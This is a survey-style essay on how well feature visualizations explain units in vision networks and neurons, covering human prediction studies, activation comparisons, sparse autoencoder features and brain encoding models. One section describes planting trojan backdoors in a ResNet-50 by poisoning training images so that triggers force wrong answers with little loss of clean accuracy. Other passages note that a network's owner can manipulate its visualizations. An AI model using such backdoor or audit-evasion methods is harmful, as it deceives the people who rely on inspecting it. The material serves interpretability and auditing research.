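An image that passes an activation test may still fail a prediction test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, scores prediction tests with a measure called explanation utility (*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists measures for debugging and for agreement between viewers):

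U = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

The subtraction matters because people can often guess part of the answer with no explanation at all.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports what its authors believe was the first test of how well people can predict activations inside a network, rather than its final answers. Each participant had to choose which of two photographs strongly excites a particular channel of GoogLeNet, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Beside the pair, participants saw nine reference images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it least. The reference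 images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% (± 4 percentage points) of trials with synthesized reference images and in 92% (± 2) with photographs. Without references they were close to chance, so the synthesized images improved accuracy by roughly 30 points and the photographs by roughly 40. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and were highly confident more often. In a second experiment with 23 people, the same layout gave 72% for synthesized images and 91% for photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthesized images and 73% for photographs.

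Feature visualization therefore helps people predict a channel's activation, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, unexpectedly helped more. The second experiment also found no significant difference between people who knew about convolutional networks and people who did not. Channels that look especially interpretable were not significantly easier to predict than channels picked at random, which counts against the suspicion that published visualizations are unrepresentative.

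Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants had to make predictions about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural pictures. That justifies the task, but a participant could still answer correctly without understanding the unit. If a channel detects wheels, for example, the photographs that excite it most will tend to show roads as well, so a participant could answer correctly by choosing the picture with a road.

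### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses a task that makes that shortcut much less useful. Both choices are now copies of the same photograph, each with a 90-by-90-pixel grey or coloured square covering part of it. In one copy the square lies where it lowers the channel's activation most, and in the other where it leaves the activation highest. The participant chooses the copy that activates the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel detects wheels should choose the copy with the wheels visible. The road doesn't help, because it appears in both copies.

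If synthesized images isolate what a unit responds to, as Nguyen and colleagues argued with the example of grass and lawn mowers, the task should favour them. The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of five main conditions, and the two first authors also did the task as experts. Chance accuracy was again 50%.

Participants with synthesized references were right in 67% of trials (± 4 points). Scores were between 66% and 67% for participants with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. These differences were not significant. Participants with no references scored 60% (± 3), so the synthesized images had an explanation utility of only about 7 points. The experts scored between 1 and 6 points higher than the online participants, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

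Participants could reach 60% without references because the photograph itself contains clues. Zimmermann and colleagues found that two strategies that use no information about the channel were each correct 63% of the time. One was to always choose the copy in which the main object was less hidden. The other was to choose the copy whose square covered the more uniform patch, such as plain sky.

Some trials were hard for any method. The activation sometimes differed only slightly between the two squares, and accuracy tended to rise with that difference. A square of fixed size also can't cover an irregular feature precisely. These limits could explain why all the scores were low, but they affected every kind of reference image, so they do not explain why synthesized images had no detectable advantage. The study tested only 18 channels, all from GoogLeNet, and accuracy varied a good deal between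 them.

### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and people might find the units of a better network easier to understand. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task to compare nine networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some had been trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned pictures. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. The analysis used the 76,000 responses that passed quality checks, with 30 participants for each unit.

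With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all the networks, compared with 50% for guessing. Synthesized images gave lower accuracy in every network tested with them. Zimmermann and colleagues did not test synthesized images for the vision transformers because they found no method they considered justified for making them. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand, and no newer network did better than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with synthesized images was significantly higher for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs still gave higher accuracy.

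The comparison may favour GoogLeNet slightly because researchers had developed the visualization method largely on that network. The 2023 procedure adjusted the number of steps and the diversity weight separately for each unit but left the other settings unchanged.

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a harder version of the task on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned pictures. They took the two photographs from slightly inside the extremes of the unit's range, at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level is still unusually exciting, since only about 10,000 in a dataset of a million would excite the unit more strongly. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthesized references and also dropped sharply with reference photographs.

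The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the activations form a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. That argument is not conclusive, because a unit that responds most to cats and somewhat less to cars could also have a smooth distribution if the pictures in each group activate it to varying degrees. Even then, the reference images would have failed to show people that the unit also responds to cars.

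Participants also had trouble judging when a synthesized image had helped them. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when participants saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthesized images. A researcher who feels sure of what a visualization means may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who is unsure, though the experiment tested crowd workers, not people who study one network for months.

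All three experiments used versions of the 2017 recipe, so they don't show how well people can predict activations from the more natural-looking images of later methods. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units with people would cost about 25,000 dollars, and they released their data to help others develop automatic measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers several such measures, which user studies compared with human judgement. One of them, called clarity, estimates how easy it is to see a common theme in a set of example images. A clear theme may still be the wrong one, so clarity can't replace testing whether people can predict activations.

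### Comparing activity layer by layer

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined activity inside the network instead of asking people. They reasoned that if a visualization shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should excite many of the same units leading to the cat output as a photograph of a cat does.

They made visualizations for GoogLeNet's output units, whose preferred classes are known from training. For each layer, they compared two pictures by ranking the layer's activations for each and computing the Spearman correlation between the rankings. Three averages give the result for a layer: the correlation between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between a visualization and photographs of its class (s_vis). The scale they used amounts to

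r = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A visualization scores 1 if it resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 within a class, 0.3 between classes and 0.32 for the visualization, the score is r = (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers and rose in the last third, nearer the output the images were optimized for. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in colours and fine textures, which the early layers detect. But they expected agreement in the middle layers, which respond to object parts and more complicated patterns.

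The mismatch is good evidence that the network processes the two kinds of picture differently. It is less certain that the visualization is a bad explanation, because the comparison counts every unit in a layer, including those with little influence on the cat output. Photographs of cats share sofas, lawns and lighting as well as ears and paws, so an image that showed only the ears and paws would lose some similarity by isolating the features that matter. One could measure this effect by cutting the ears and paws out of photographs, placing them on a grey background and running the same comparison. If those cut-outs also scored near 0, the visualizations' low scores would be much weaker evidence that they are bad explanations.

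Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Activity could be highly similar in a late layer even if it differed in earlier layers, so a good score would not show that an image is trustworthy. They also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations unrelated to how its units respond to photographs.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper contains mathematical results on how much a viewer can infer from a visualization. The viewer receives the pictures that excite a unit most and least, with the activation for each, and can use any rule to predict f(x), the activation for another picture x.

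One rule is to always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum. If activations run from 0 to 10, the guess is always 5 and is never wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two pictures and the same two activations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The result still holds if the viewer knows that the network was trained to minimize its errors on a dataset, or that f is made of linear pieces, as in many common networks. In these cases the viewer also can't be sure whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

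Even a linear unit with two or more inputs fails the test when each pixel can vary only between 0 and 1, as in Geirhos and colleagues' work. For example, units with weights (6, 1) and (1, 6) both respond most to (1, 1), with an activation of 7, and least to (0, 0), with an activation of 0, so their visualizations are identical. Yet the image (1, 0) produces an activation of 6 in one unit and 1 in the other. The earlier result, that the best image for a linear target predicts its response to every other image, applies when contrast is capped instead. With a cap of 10, the best images for these two units would be about (9.9, 1.6) and (1.6, 9.9), and the viewer could tell the units apart. A contrast cap does not solve the problem for nonlinear units.

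These worst-case results establish that a misleading alternative always exists, but not that training often produces one. The participants who scored 82% in the easy two-photograph task were clearly getting useful information from the images, so visualizations of ordinary units are less misleading than the theorems allow. The theorems also assume that the viewer sees only a single maximum, whereas researchers often examine varied images and photographs alongside it. The theorems do show that finding the true maximum is not enough reason to trust a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks whose units obey stronger mathematical restrictions or moving away from activation maximization.

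### Units with a known answer

A visualization is easier to judge when the researcher has another way to find out what the unit does. Physiologists have long used tuning curves for this. They vary one property of a stimulus, such as the orientation of a bar, and plot the response at each value. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), published in the online journal *Distill*, Cammarata and colleagues compared visualizations of units that respond to curved lines with the units' tuning curves.

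A tuning curve describes much more of a unit's behaviour than the peak alone. Two units might both respond most to an arc opening upwards, with an activation of 100, but when the arc turns by 20 degrees, one might fall to 10 and the other only to 90. Their visualizations could look the same even though the first unit is much more selective for orientation. But to measure a tuning curve, a researcher has to know which property to vary. A curve detector's visualization suggests varying orientation, whereas a unit that responds to fur has no obvious equivalent.

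Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created known answers by planting faults in a ResNet-50. Each fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the picture. They planted twelve by altering a small fraction of the training pictures and training the network for two more passes through the data:

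- Four triggers were small patches pasted into the picture. A smiley emoji, for instance, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.
- Four were styles. Redrawing any picture with the texture of elephant skin made the network answer "ice cream" every time.
- Four were ordinary objects already in the picture. A fork made the network answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time.

The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone checking it on an ordinary test set would have little reason to suspect a problem.

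Casper and colleagues then applied nine methods of synthesizing images, including four versions of feature visualization, and kept each method's ten best images for every fault. They showed the images to 1,000 people, with 100 assigned to each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine together. Each person chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

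No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. Visualizing the affected output unit with the Fourier coordinates from the 2017 recipe did not convincingly succeed, but visualizing it with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position was among the best methods. The two methods had the same objective and differed only in how they represented the image, which is strong evidence that the choice of image constraints can determine whether a visualization is useful. The other leading methods came from research on adversarial examples. Visualizing hidden units linked to the affected output worked less well than visualizing the output itself, and no method was generally successful at revealing the style triggers.

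A visualization that fails this test may still correctly show what excites the unit most. The bullfrog unit responds to both bullfrogs and the planted emoji, and a search for the maximum may not show both. Four of the faults also worked only in pictures of one class. For example, a green star made the network answer "orangutan" only if it appeared on a wallet. Most of the other methods built their triggers into pictures of the right class, while feature visualization started from scratch, which probably put it at a disadvantage on these four faults.

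In other respects the task was easier than finding a real fault. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn planted faults unusually strongly, and the participants chose from eight options that included the correct trigger. The benchmark had only twelve faults, so a different benchmark could rank the methods differently.

Still, planted faults test a possible advantage of synthesized images that the two-photograph task does not. If a researcher's photographs contain no smiley emoji, looking at the ones that excite the bullfrog unit most will never reveal the fault, whereas a synthesized image might. Borowski and colleagues found that photographs explain responses to photographs better than synthesized images do, but they did not test whether a researcher can use photographs to detect a unit's response to patterns missing from the collection.

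### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that it was never meant to meet the standard of these tests on its own. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". On this view, an image suggests what a unit may detect, and researchers then check this with photographs, tuning curves or changes to the network. Researchers studied the dog-fur unit in this way.

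Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. They recommend always combining it with other methods, including examining photographs from the dataset. They add that even this combination may be unreliable, because someone who controls the network can also manipulate which photographs excite a unit.

The reply is a good defence of researchers who carry out the checks, but not of publishing a visualization alone as an account of what a unit does. It also raises the empirical question of whether visualizations are a better source of hypotheses than the alternatives. People made better predictions from photographs in the easy two-photograph task, which suggests that photographs are the better source for a unit's behaviour on natural pictures. When a trigger is missing from the dataset, synthesis has the advantage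 because it can still suggest a hypothesis. Casper and colleagues got their highest score by showing people the images from all nine methods together, although the lead was not statistically significant. A researcher with time to check several hypotheses would therefore do well to use more than one method.

### Prediction tests for sparse features

More recent work often studies features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single units, and often replaces human participants with a language model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which researchers developed mainly for language models. One model writes a description of a feature based on inputs that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other inputs, and the description's score is the accuracy of those predictions. OpenAI introduced a version with GPT-4 in 2023.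 Delphi, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2024, cut the cost about 150-fold, partly by having the model predict only whether a given input activates the feature. Borowski and colleagues ran a similar prediction test using images instead of words.

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) returns to using pictures to explain features. It addresses features that become active in the same places for different reasons. In photographs of birds, one feature may respond to the presence of a spotted pattern and another to how dense the spots are. Both features can respond most strongly to nearly the same photographs, and even to nearly the same regions within them.

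Their method changes the feature and looks at what happens to the picture. A vision transformer describes each patch of a photograph with a list of numbers, h. The sparse autoencoder gives feature k an activation z_k in that patch and a direction w_k, which is what the feature contributes to h. The method replaces h with

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z_k·w_k,

where γ sets how much of the feature to keep. At γ = 1 nothing changes, at γ = 0 the feature's contribution disappears, and at γ = 3 it triples. The method edits only the patches that account for most of the feature's activity. A separately trained decoder then turns the edited descriptions back into an image. For one feature, the most exciting photographs showed birds with pale tails, but the birds' poses and the fact that some were flying offered other explanations. Increasing the feature turned the tail white, which pointed to colour.

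To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues removed features that were inactive, active too often or active mainly on backgrounds, then drew 1,000 of the rest at random. For each feature they chose five pairs of new photographs that were similar overall but activated it to very different degrees. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra had to identify the photograph in each pair with the higher activation, so chance was 50%. The table shows its accuracy in per cent for two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on two collections of bird photographs (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. "Top" means the photographs that activate the feature most, "bottom" means photographs with low activation, and "edits" means the reconstructed images.

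| Photographs and vision model | Top | Top and edits | Top and bottom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
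| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding the edited images to the top and bottom photographs improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. With 5,000 pairs, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be chance, but a real benefit is likely because the gains were consistent on birds and cars. Adding the bottom photographs to the top ones helped more, improving accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Borowski and colleagues also found that people predict better when they see what fails to excite a channel as well as what excites it. A researcher who shows only the most exciting images could probably gain more by adding the least exciting photographs than by adding edits.

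The judge was a language model, so the scores do not measure how much people would learn from the same pictures. In the planted-fault benchmark, people did better than CLIP, the automatic judge Casper and colleagues used, though GPT-5.6-Terra is far more capable than CLIP.

The experiment also didn't include images made by activation maximization, so it doesn't show whether those would have helped as much. Unlike those images, an edited reconstruction starts from a photograph and usually still looks like one, but the edit may not change the feature's activation as intended. Gu and colleagues found that edits to features of single patches moved the activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The rate was 87.0% for features of the whole image, which they edited through combinations of patch features. Before using such a picture to explain a feature, a researcher would need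 to run the reconstruction back through the network and confirm that the activation had changed as intended.

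## Why neurons are tested and network units seldom are

Neuroscientists who synthesize an image for a neuron usually then show it to the animal, while researchers who synthesize an image for a network unit often do no further testing. This contrast holds mainly for activation tests. Prediction tests are uncommon in both fields, and the largest one, by Zimmermann and colleagues, was on network units. Researchers may therefore skip the two kinds of test for different reasons.

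### What the search already computes

The search for a network unit's best image already gives the unit's true response to that image, but the search for a neuron's most exciting input (MEI) gives only an encoding model's prediction of the neuron's response. Walker and colleagues conclude that predictions from such models "require experimental verification".

Neurons are also tested because their responses are noisy. XDream doesn't rely on a model of the neuron that could be wrong, yet Ponce and colleagues still retested one neuron's evolved images. Suppose 200 images each evoke 20 spikes on average, with Poisson noise. If each image is shown once, the highest count will probably exceed 30, even though all the images are equally effective. A network unit's highest response can't be due to chance, because the unit responds the same way each time an image is repeated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*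 (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how neuroscience might make AI systems safer, lists noise among the main differences between interpreting brains and interpreting networks. It adds that many of neuroscience's methods exist to cope with noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem that network researchers don't have.

Testing a network unit's activation is therefore largely redundant, but researchers still need to compare it with the activations that control images produce in the same unit. An activation of 12 means little without knowing whether the best photograph reaches 5 or 15, and whether an image made for a neighbouring unit reaches 11.

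None of this explains why prediction tests are rare, because they are as informative for a unit as for a neuron.

### Adjusting the procedure by eye

Research habits may also contribute. *Feature Visualization*, an essay from the Explainable Intelligent Systems project that shares its title with the 2017 article, points out that the field has no culture of pre-registration, the practice of committing to a procedure before seeing its results. The computer adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, but researchers also adjust the procedure, keeping changes that make the pictures easier to understand.

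The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries several statistical analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. The network corresponds to the data, the visualization procedure to the analysis, and the image to the result. The researcher's feeling that the image makes sense serves as the threshold for significance. Suppose a unit detects nothing that people have a word for, and each choice of settings has a 10% chance of producing a picture that looks like an object. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one such picture from 20 choices is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, similar settings give similar pictures, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of attempts.

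On this argument, such images can suggest a hypothesis about a unit but cannot confirm it. A collection of understandable images also does not show that the network is understandable, because the researchers selected for that quality. The essay still defends the practice as a necessary first step when nobody has a clear hypothesis to test.

Neuroscientists adjust their procedures by eye too. Walker and colleagues chose the strength of their frequency filter by looking at the resulting images. But they then had to fix the MEIs before recording the neurons' responses to them. This gives some of the protection of pre-registration, though researchers could still choose which comparisons to report. A network researcher can check an image and replace it within minutes, so they don't have to commit to an image before testing it. Easier access to network units may therefore be part of the reason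 they are tested less often.

### What the image is for

The two kinds of image also tend to support different claims. Walker and colleagues used MEIs to argue that neurons in mouse V1 prefer more complex features than the oriented edges that Hubel and Wiesel described. They chose V1 because its receptive fields are so well studied, which made it a demanding test of the method. A claim that contradicts decades of work on an animal needs to be supported by recordings from that animal. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert presented feature visualization as one tool among several, and an image used only to suggest what to investigate next needs less support.

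This defence is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the image for more. Mineault and colleagues list auditing, in which people would examine a network's internal workings for problems that ordinary tests miss, among the ways interpretability could make AI systems safer. An auditor who approves a network because none of its units' images look worrying is predicting how those units will respond to other inputs. That prediction needs to be tested, whatever the image's original purpose.

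### The cost of a prediction test

The neuron's response is the obvious score for an activation test. A prediction test also needs a person or a rule to make predictions from the synthesized image, and researchers have not agreed on a standard method. Paying people to make the predictions is expensive, and with neurons each test photograph also takes recording time.

The work required explains why nobody has tested every unit in a large network, but it is a weaker reason for not testing a single unit. A researcher could write down what the image seems to show, have someone mark which of 400 photographs fit that description, and compare the marks with the unit's activations. At ten seconds per photograph, the marking would take a little over an hour. Papers about one unit probably lack a prediction test more because of habit and purpose than because of the work involved.

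### Brain studies that stop at the model

Some brain researchers also synthesize images without showing them to a brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualization to TRIBE v2, an encoding model that predicts the fMRI signal at about 20,000 points on the human cortex. It takes its visual features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. For each of seven brain regions, the search minimized

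L = −(mean prediction in the region) + β·(mean prediction elsewhere) + λ‖S‖²,

where S holds the image's Fourier coefficients, β is 1 and λ is 0.001. The middle term discourages images that excite the whole cortex. It resembles the one-hot goal of Bashivan and colleagues, but without their baseline, so lowering the average prediction elsewhere counts as much as raising it in the target region.

Bladon and Bent worked without an image generator, because a generator might itself have introduced faces into the images. They ran five searches of 3,000 steps for each region. Images for the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, contained shapes like eyes, noses and mouths. Images for the middle temporal area, which responds to motion, showed streaks like those in a photograph of a fast-moving object, although the search could produce only still pictures. Images for the parahippocampal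 place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, showed only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as scenes.

The best image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. A drawing of a face scored 0.039 and random noise −0.020. The fourfold comparison uses only one photograph, and activation is measured in standard deviations from an average, so the ratio depends on where zero is set. With the noise score as the baseline, the ratio falls to about 3.6. Bladon and Bent do not describe matching the contrast of the photograph and the synthesized image. They also presented the photograph to the model as a video of 64 identical frames, unlike the clips used to train it, which could have distorted the prediction.

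Nobody has viewed these images in a scanner. Bladon and Bent leave claims about the cortex to future work and claim only that the encoding model has learned the known preferences of these regions. The search gives them the exact value they need for that claim, as it does for a network unit, and they know what to expect from earlier brain research. But some images had a higher predicted activation in a region other than the intended one. The image for V2 scored higher in V1 (0.158) than in V2 (0.138), and the image for V3 scored higher in V4 (0.251) than in V3 (0.179).

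Judging the images by eye is a weaker part of the study. In the figure that shows all 35 results, Bladon and Bent replaced one face-area image with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. They disclose this and recommend choosing representative images by inspection, because the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most facelike. But an image chosen because it looks like a face is poor evidence that the search tends to produce faces. A stronger test would ask people who don't know the targets to match each unselected image to one of the seven regions. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

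#### Describing monkey neurons in words

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, also stop at the model, although their claims are about neurons. They studied encoding models of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4. For each neuron, the procedure had four steps:

- The encoding model picked out the 15 photographs, from 1.2 million in ImageNet, with the highest predicted responses.
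- The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro worked from detailed captions of those photographs and wrote a short description of what excites the neuron.
- The image generator Imagen 4.0 made new pictures from that description.
- The encoding model predicted the neuron's response to the new pictures, after a search over small shifts, rotations and changes of size.

For 96.1% of the V4 neurons, the best new picture had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural photographs. When Lad and colleagues shifted, rotated and resized random photographs in the same way, only 8.8% of neurons reached that level. In V1, the figures were 96.1% and 8.1%. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked almost as well in V4 but less well in V1. In V1, they produced pictures in the lowest 5% of predicted responses for 56.6% of neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs.

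Making new exciting pictures from a written description is a harder test than an ordinary activation test, because a few sentences have to contain enough information to make the pictures. It still doesn't show whether the description is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to any dark spot with a bright highlight. Pictures made from the description "a glossy animal eye surrounded by fur" would excite the neuron, so the description would pass, but a reader would wrongly predict that the neuron won't respond to a wet pebble. To find such errors, researchers would have to use the descriptions to predict responses to photographs that were chosen without using the descriptions.

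Lad and colleagues call recordings from animals an essential next step. They included only neurons whose average responses correlated above 0.4 with the model's predictions, which kept 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 and 52% in V4. They also point out that similar models, such as those of Willeke and colleagues, have predicted responses to synthesized images well in monkeys. But the photographs came from ImageNet, which overlaps heavily with the training data of the language model, the image generator and the network behind the V4 model. The comparison with random photographs rules out shared biases as the whole explanation, but the descriptions may not hold for other kinds of picture.

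Here the activation test is still missing, even though the model may be wrong about the neurons. The risk of model error is a good reason to test a neuron, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### When a network is explained through a substitute

Network researchers sometimes also optimize an image on something they have fitted to the system. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its encoder turns the layer's activations a into a list of features z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation â. Training minimizes

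‖a − â‖² + λ Σₗ |zₗ|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards using few features, since one feature with a value of 5 adds 5λ to the total, while five features with a value of 2 each add 10λ.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 computes just before it classifies a photograph into one of ten classes. He then ran activation maximization through both the network and the encoder, with a total-variation penalty and random transformations. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes emerged from the noise and then took on a golf ball's texture.

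The search computes the feature's value exactly, but the feature belongs to the autoencoder, not the original network. Its value can be misleading when the synthesized image produces activations unlike those in the autoencoder's training data. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a₂ is always zero for photographs. The encoder computes the feature's value as z = a₁ + a₂, and the decoder returns (z, 0). This reconstructs the activations for photographs perfectly, so training doesn't change it. But a search can find an image with activations (0, 10), which gives the feature a value of 10. If the network's golf-ball score depends only on a₁, the image strongly excites the "golf ball" feature but adds nothing to the golf-ball score. An encoding model can go wrong in the same way with an image unlike its training photographs, but in a network the researcher can detect the problem immediately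 by comparing (0, 10) with the reconstruction (10, 0).

The features may also depend on chance in training. Flovik trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and each produced a different set of features. However, when he suppressed the main feature for a class in each autoencoder, the effects on the network's accuracy were nearly identical. An image of a feature may therefore show something specific to one autoencoder, even when the feature's effect on the network is stable across autoencoders.

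#### Testing a feature by changing the network

Flovik tested the features by editing the weights that turn the 512 numbers into class scores. If w is the weight from activation j to a class and cⱼ is the decoder's weight from the chosen feature to activation j, suppression replaces w with

w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|),

where α sets the strength. For w = 2 and cⱼ = 0.5, the new weight is 1 at α = 1 and 0 at α = 2. Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely changed the other classes.

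Another feature responded to towers, and the photographs that excited it most included both churches and tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected its recognition of churches, probably because churches have other characteristics that the network can use. The photographs alone could not have revealed this difference.

Such edits show that a feature affects the network's output, but they do not show that the synthesized image describes the feature correctly. These features also came from the last step before the output in a ten-class network, where a strong link between one feature and one class is not surprising.

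Researchers who study language models use a similar check called steering. They add a feature's direction to the network's activations and observe how the output changes. Mineault and colleagues describe steering as an important tool for verifying features found by sparse autoencoders. Researchers therefore do test network features when they find them through a fitted model, which fits the idea that they usually skip activation tests because the search has already measured the activation. However, steering tests only a feature's effect on the output. A feature that makes a model write about bridges when strengthened might also become active for inputs unrelated to bridges.

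### Brain models as ground truth

Most of *NeuroAI for AI Safety* discusses proposals for using brain research to make AI systems safer, one of which centers on encoding models. Slightly altered pictures can fool a classifier, but human and animal vision is much more robust. Mineault and colleagues therefore propose training accurate encoding models of the visual system, working out how they produce robust responses, and building the same mechanisms into AI. An encoding model is much easier to study than a brain because researchers can read all its weights, edit any part of it, and test it on any number of images.

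In its comparison of research methods, the same review pairs inception loops with the search for maximizing images in artificial networks. Both methods include such a search, but an inception loop also tests the resulting images on the animal's neurons, and the review lists no equivalent step for networks.

Mineault and colleagues estimate how much data a good encoding model would need. They combined ten studies and found that accuracy, measured as a fraction of the variance a perfect model could explain, roughly follows σ(a·log t + c), where t is the recording time, a and c are fitted constants, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). By this estimate, reaching 80% would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. They call this a best case because the test images were generally similar to the training images.

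The proposal depends on images unlike the training images. An encoding model could predict 80% of the explainable variance for photographs and still be fooled by altered pictures that wouldn't fool the animal. It could also be robust for reasons unrelated to the brain. The V4 model that Lad and colleagues used takes its features from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, so any robustness it showed might come entirely from that training and not from the monkeys' neurons. Showing the altered pictures to animals and comparing their responses with the model's predictions would help settle this.

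Researchers can use an encoding model as ground truth when testing a search method, because they can check exactly how strongly the model responds to each image the method finds. They can also use it to predict the neuron's responses to photographs like those used to fit it, and to choose which images to show an animal. But they can't use it to confirm that its own MEIs excite the neuron, and a second model fitted to the same recordings may make the same mistakes.

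### A protocol for a network unit

A network researcher can do most of what neuroscientists do without an animal. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher chooses one unit in an image classifier, fixes the synthesis settings in advance and makes nine images. Three people who know nothing else about the unit look at the images and write down what they think excites it. All three write "wheels with spokes". Before calculating any other activations, the researcher decides that the best image must excite the unit more than every control does, and that the "wheels with spokes" rule must be right for at least 70% of new photographs.

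The unit easily passes the activation test, in which all images have the same mean luminance and RMS contrast. The best synthesized image activates the unit at 12.0. The best of 10,000 photographs kept out of training, each cropped to the unit's receptive field, reaches 9.1. Among images synthesized with the same settings for 50 other units in the layer, the best reaches 4.2. Randomizing the Fourier phases of the synthesized image while keeping the magnitudes preserves the amount of fine detail but destroys the shapes, and the resulting image reaches 1.3.

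The prediction test uses 400 different photographs, 200 from the top tenth of the unit's activations and 200 from the rest of its range. Someone who can't see the activations marks every photograph that contains a wheel with spokes, which comes to 62 in the high group and 54 in the low group. The rule is right for those 62 and for the 146 unmarked photographs in the low group, or 208 of the 400 (52%). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the rule is not detectably better than guessing and the unit fails the test.

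The errors include exciting photographs of umbrellas seen from below, spider webs and dandelion heads. Many of the wheels in the low group have spokes too small to see. The researcher therefore proposes a new rule, "thin lines spreading out from a point". Because the rule is based on these photographs, it must be tested on 400 new ones. It fits 171 in the high group and 29 in the low group, so it is right for 342 of the 400, or 85.5%.

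#### A second training run

The researcher next retrains the same network design from different random weights. One unit in the new network correlates at 0.74 with the original unit across 10,000 photographs. The researcher chose this unit as the best match among hundreds, which inflates the correlation, so the remaining comparisons use other photographs. The original synthesized image activates the matching unit at only 5.0, while the best photograph reaches 8.3. But the rule about spreading lines is right for 79% of a new set of photographs.

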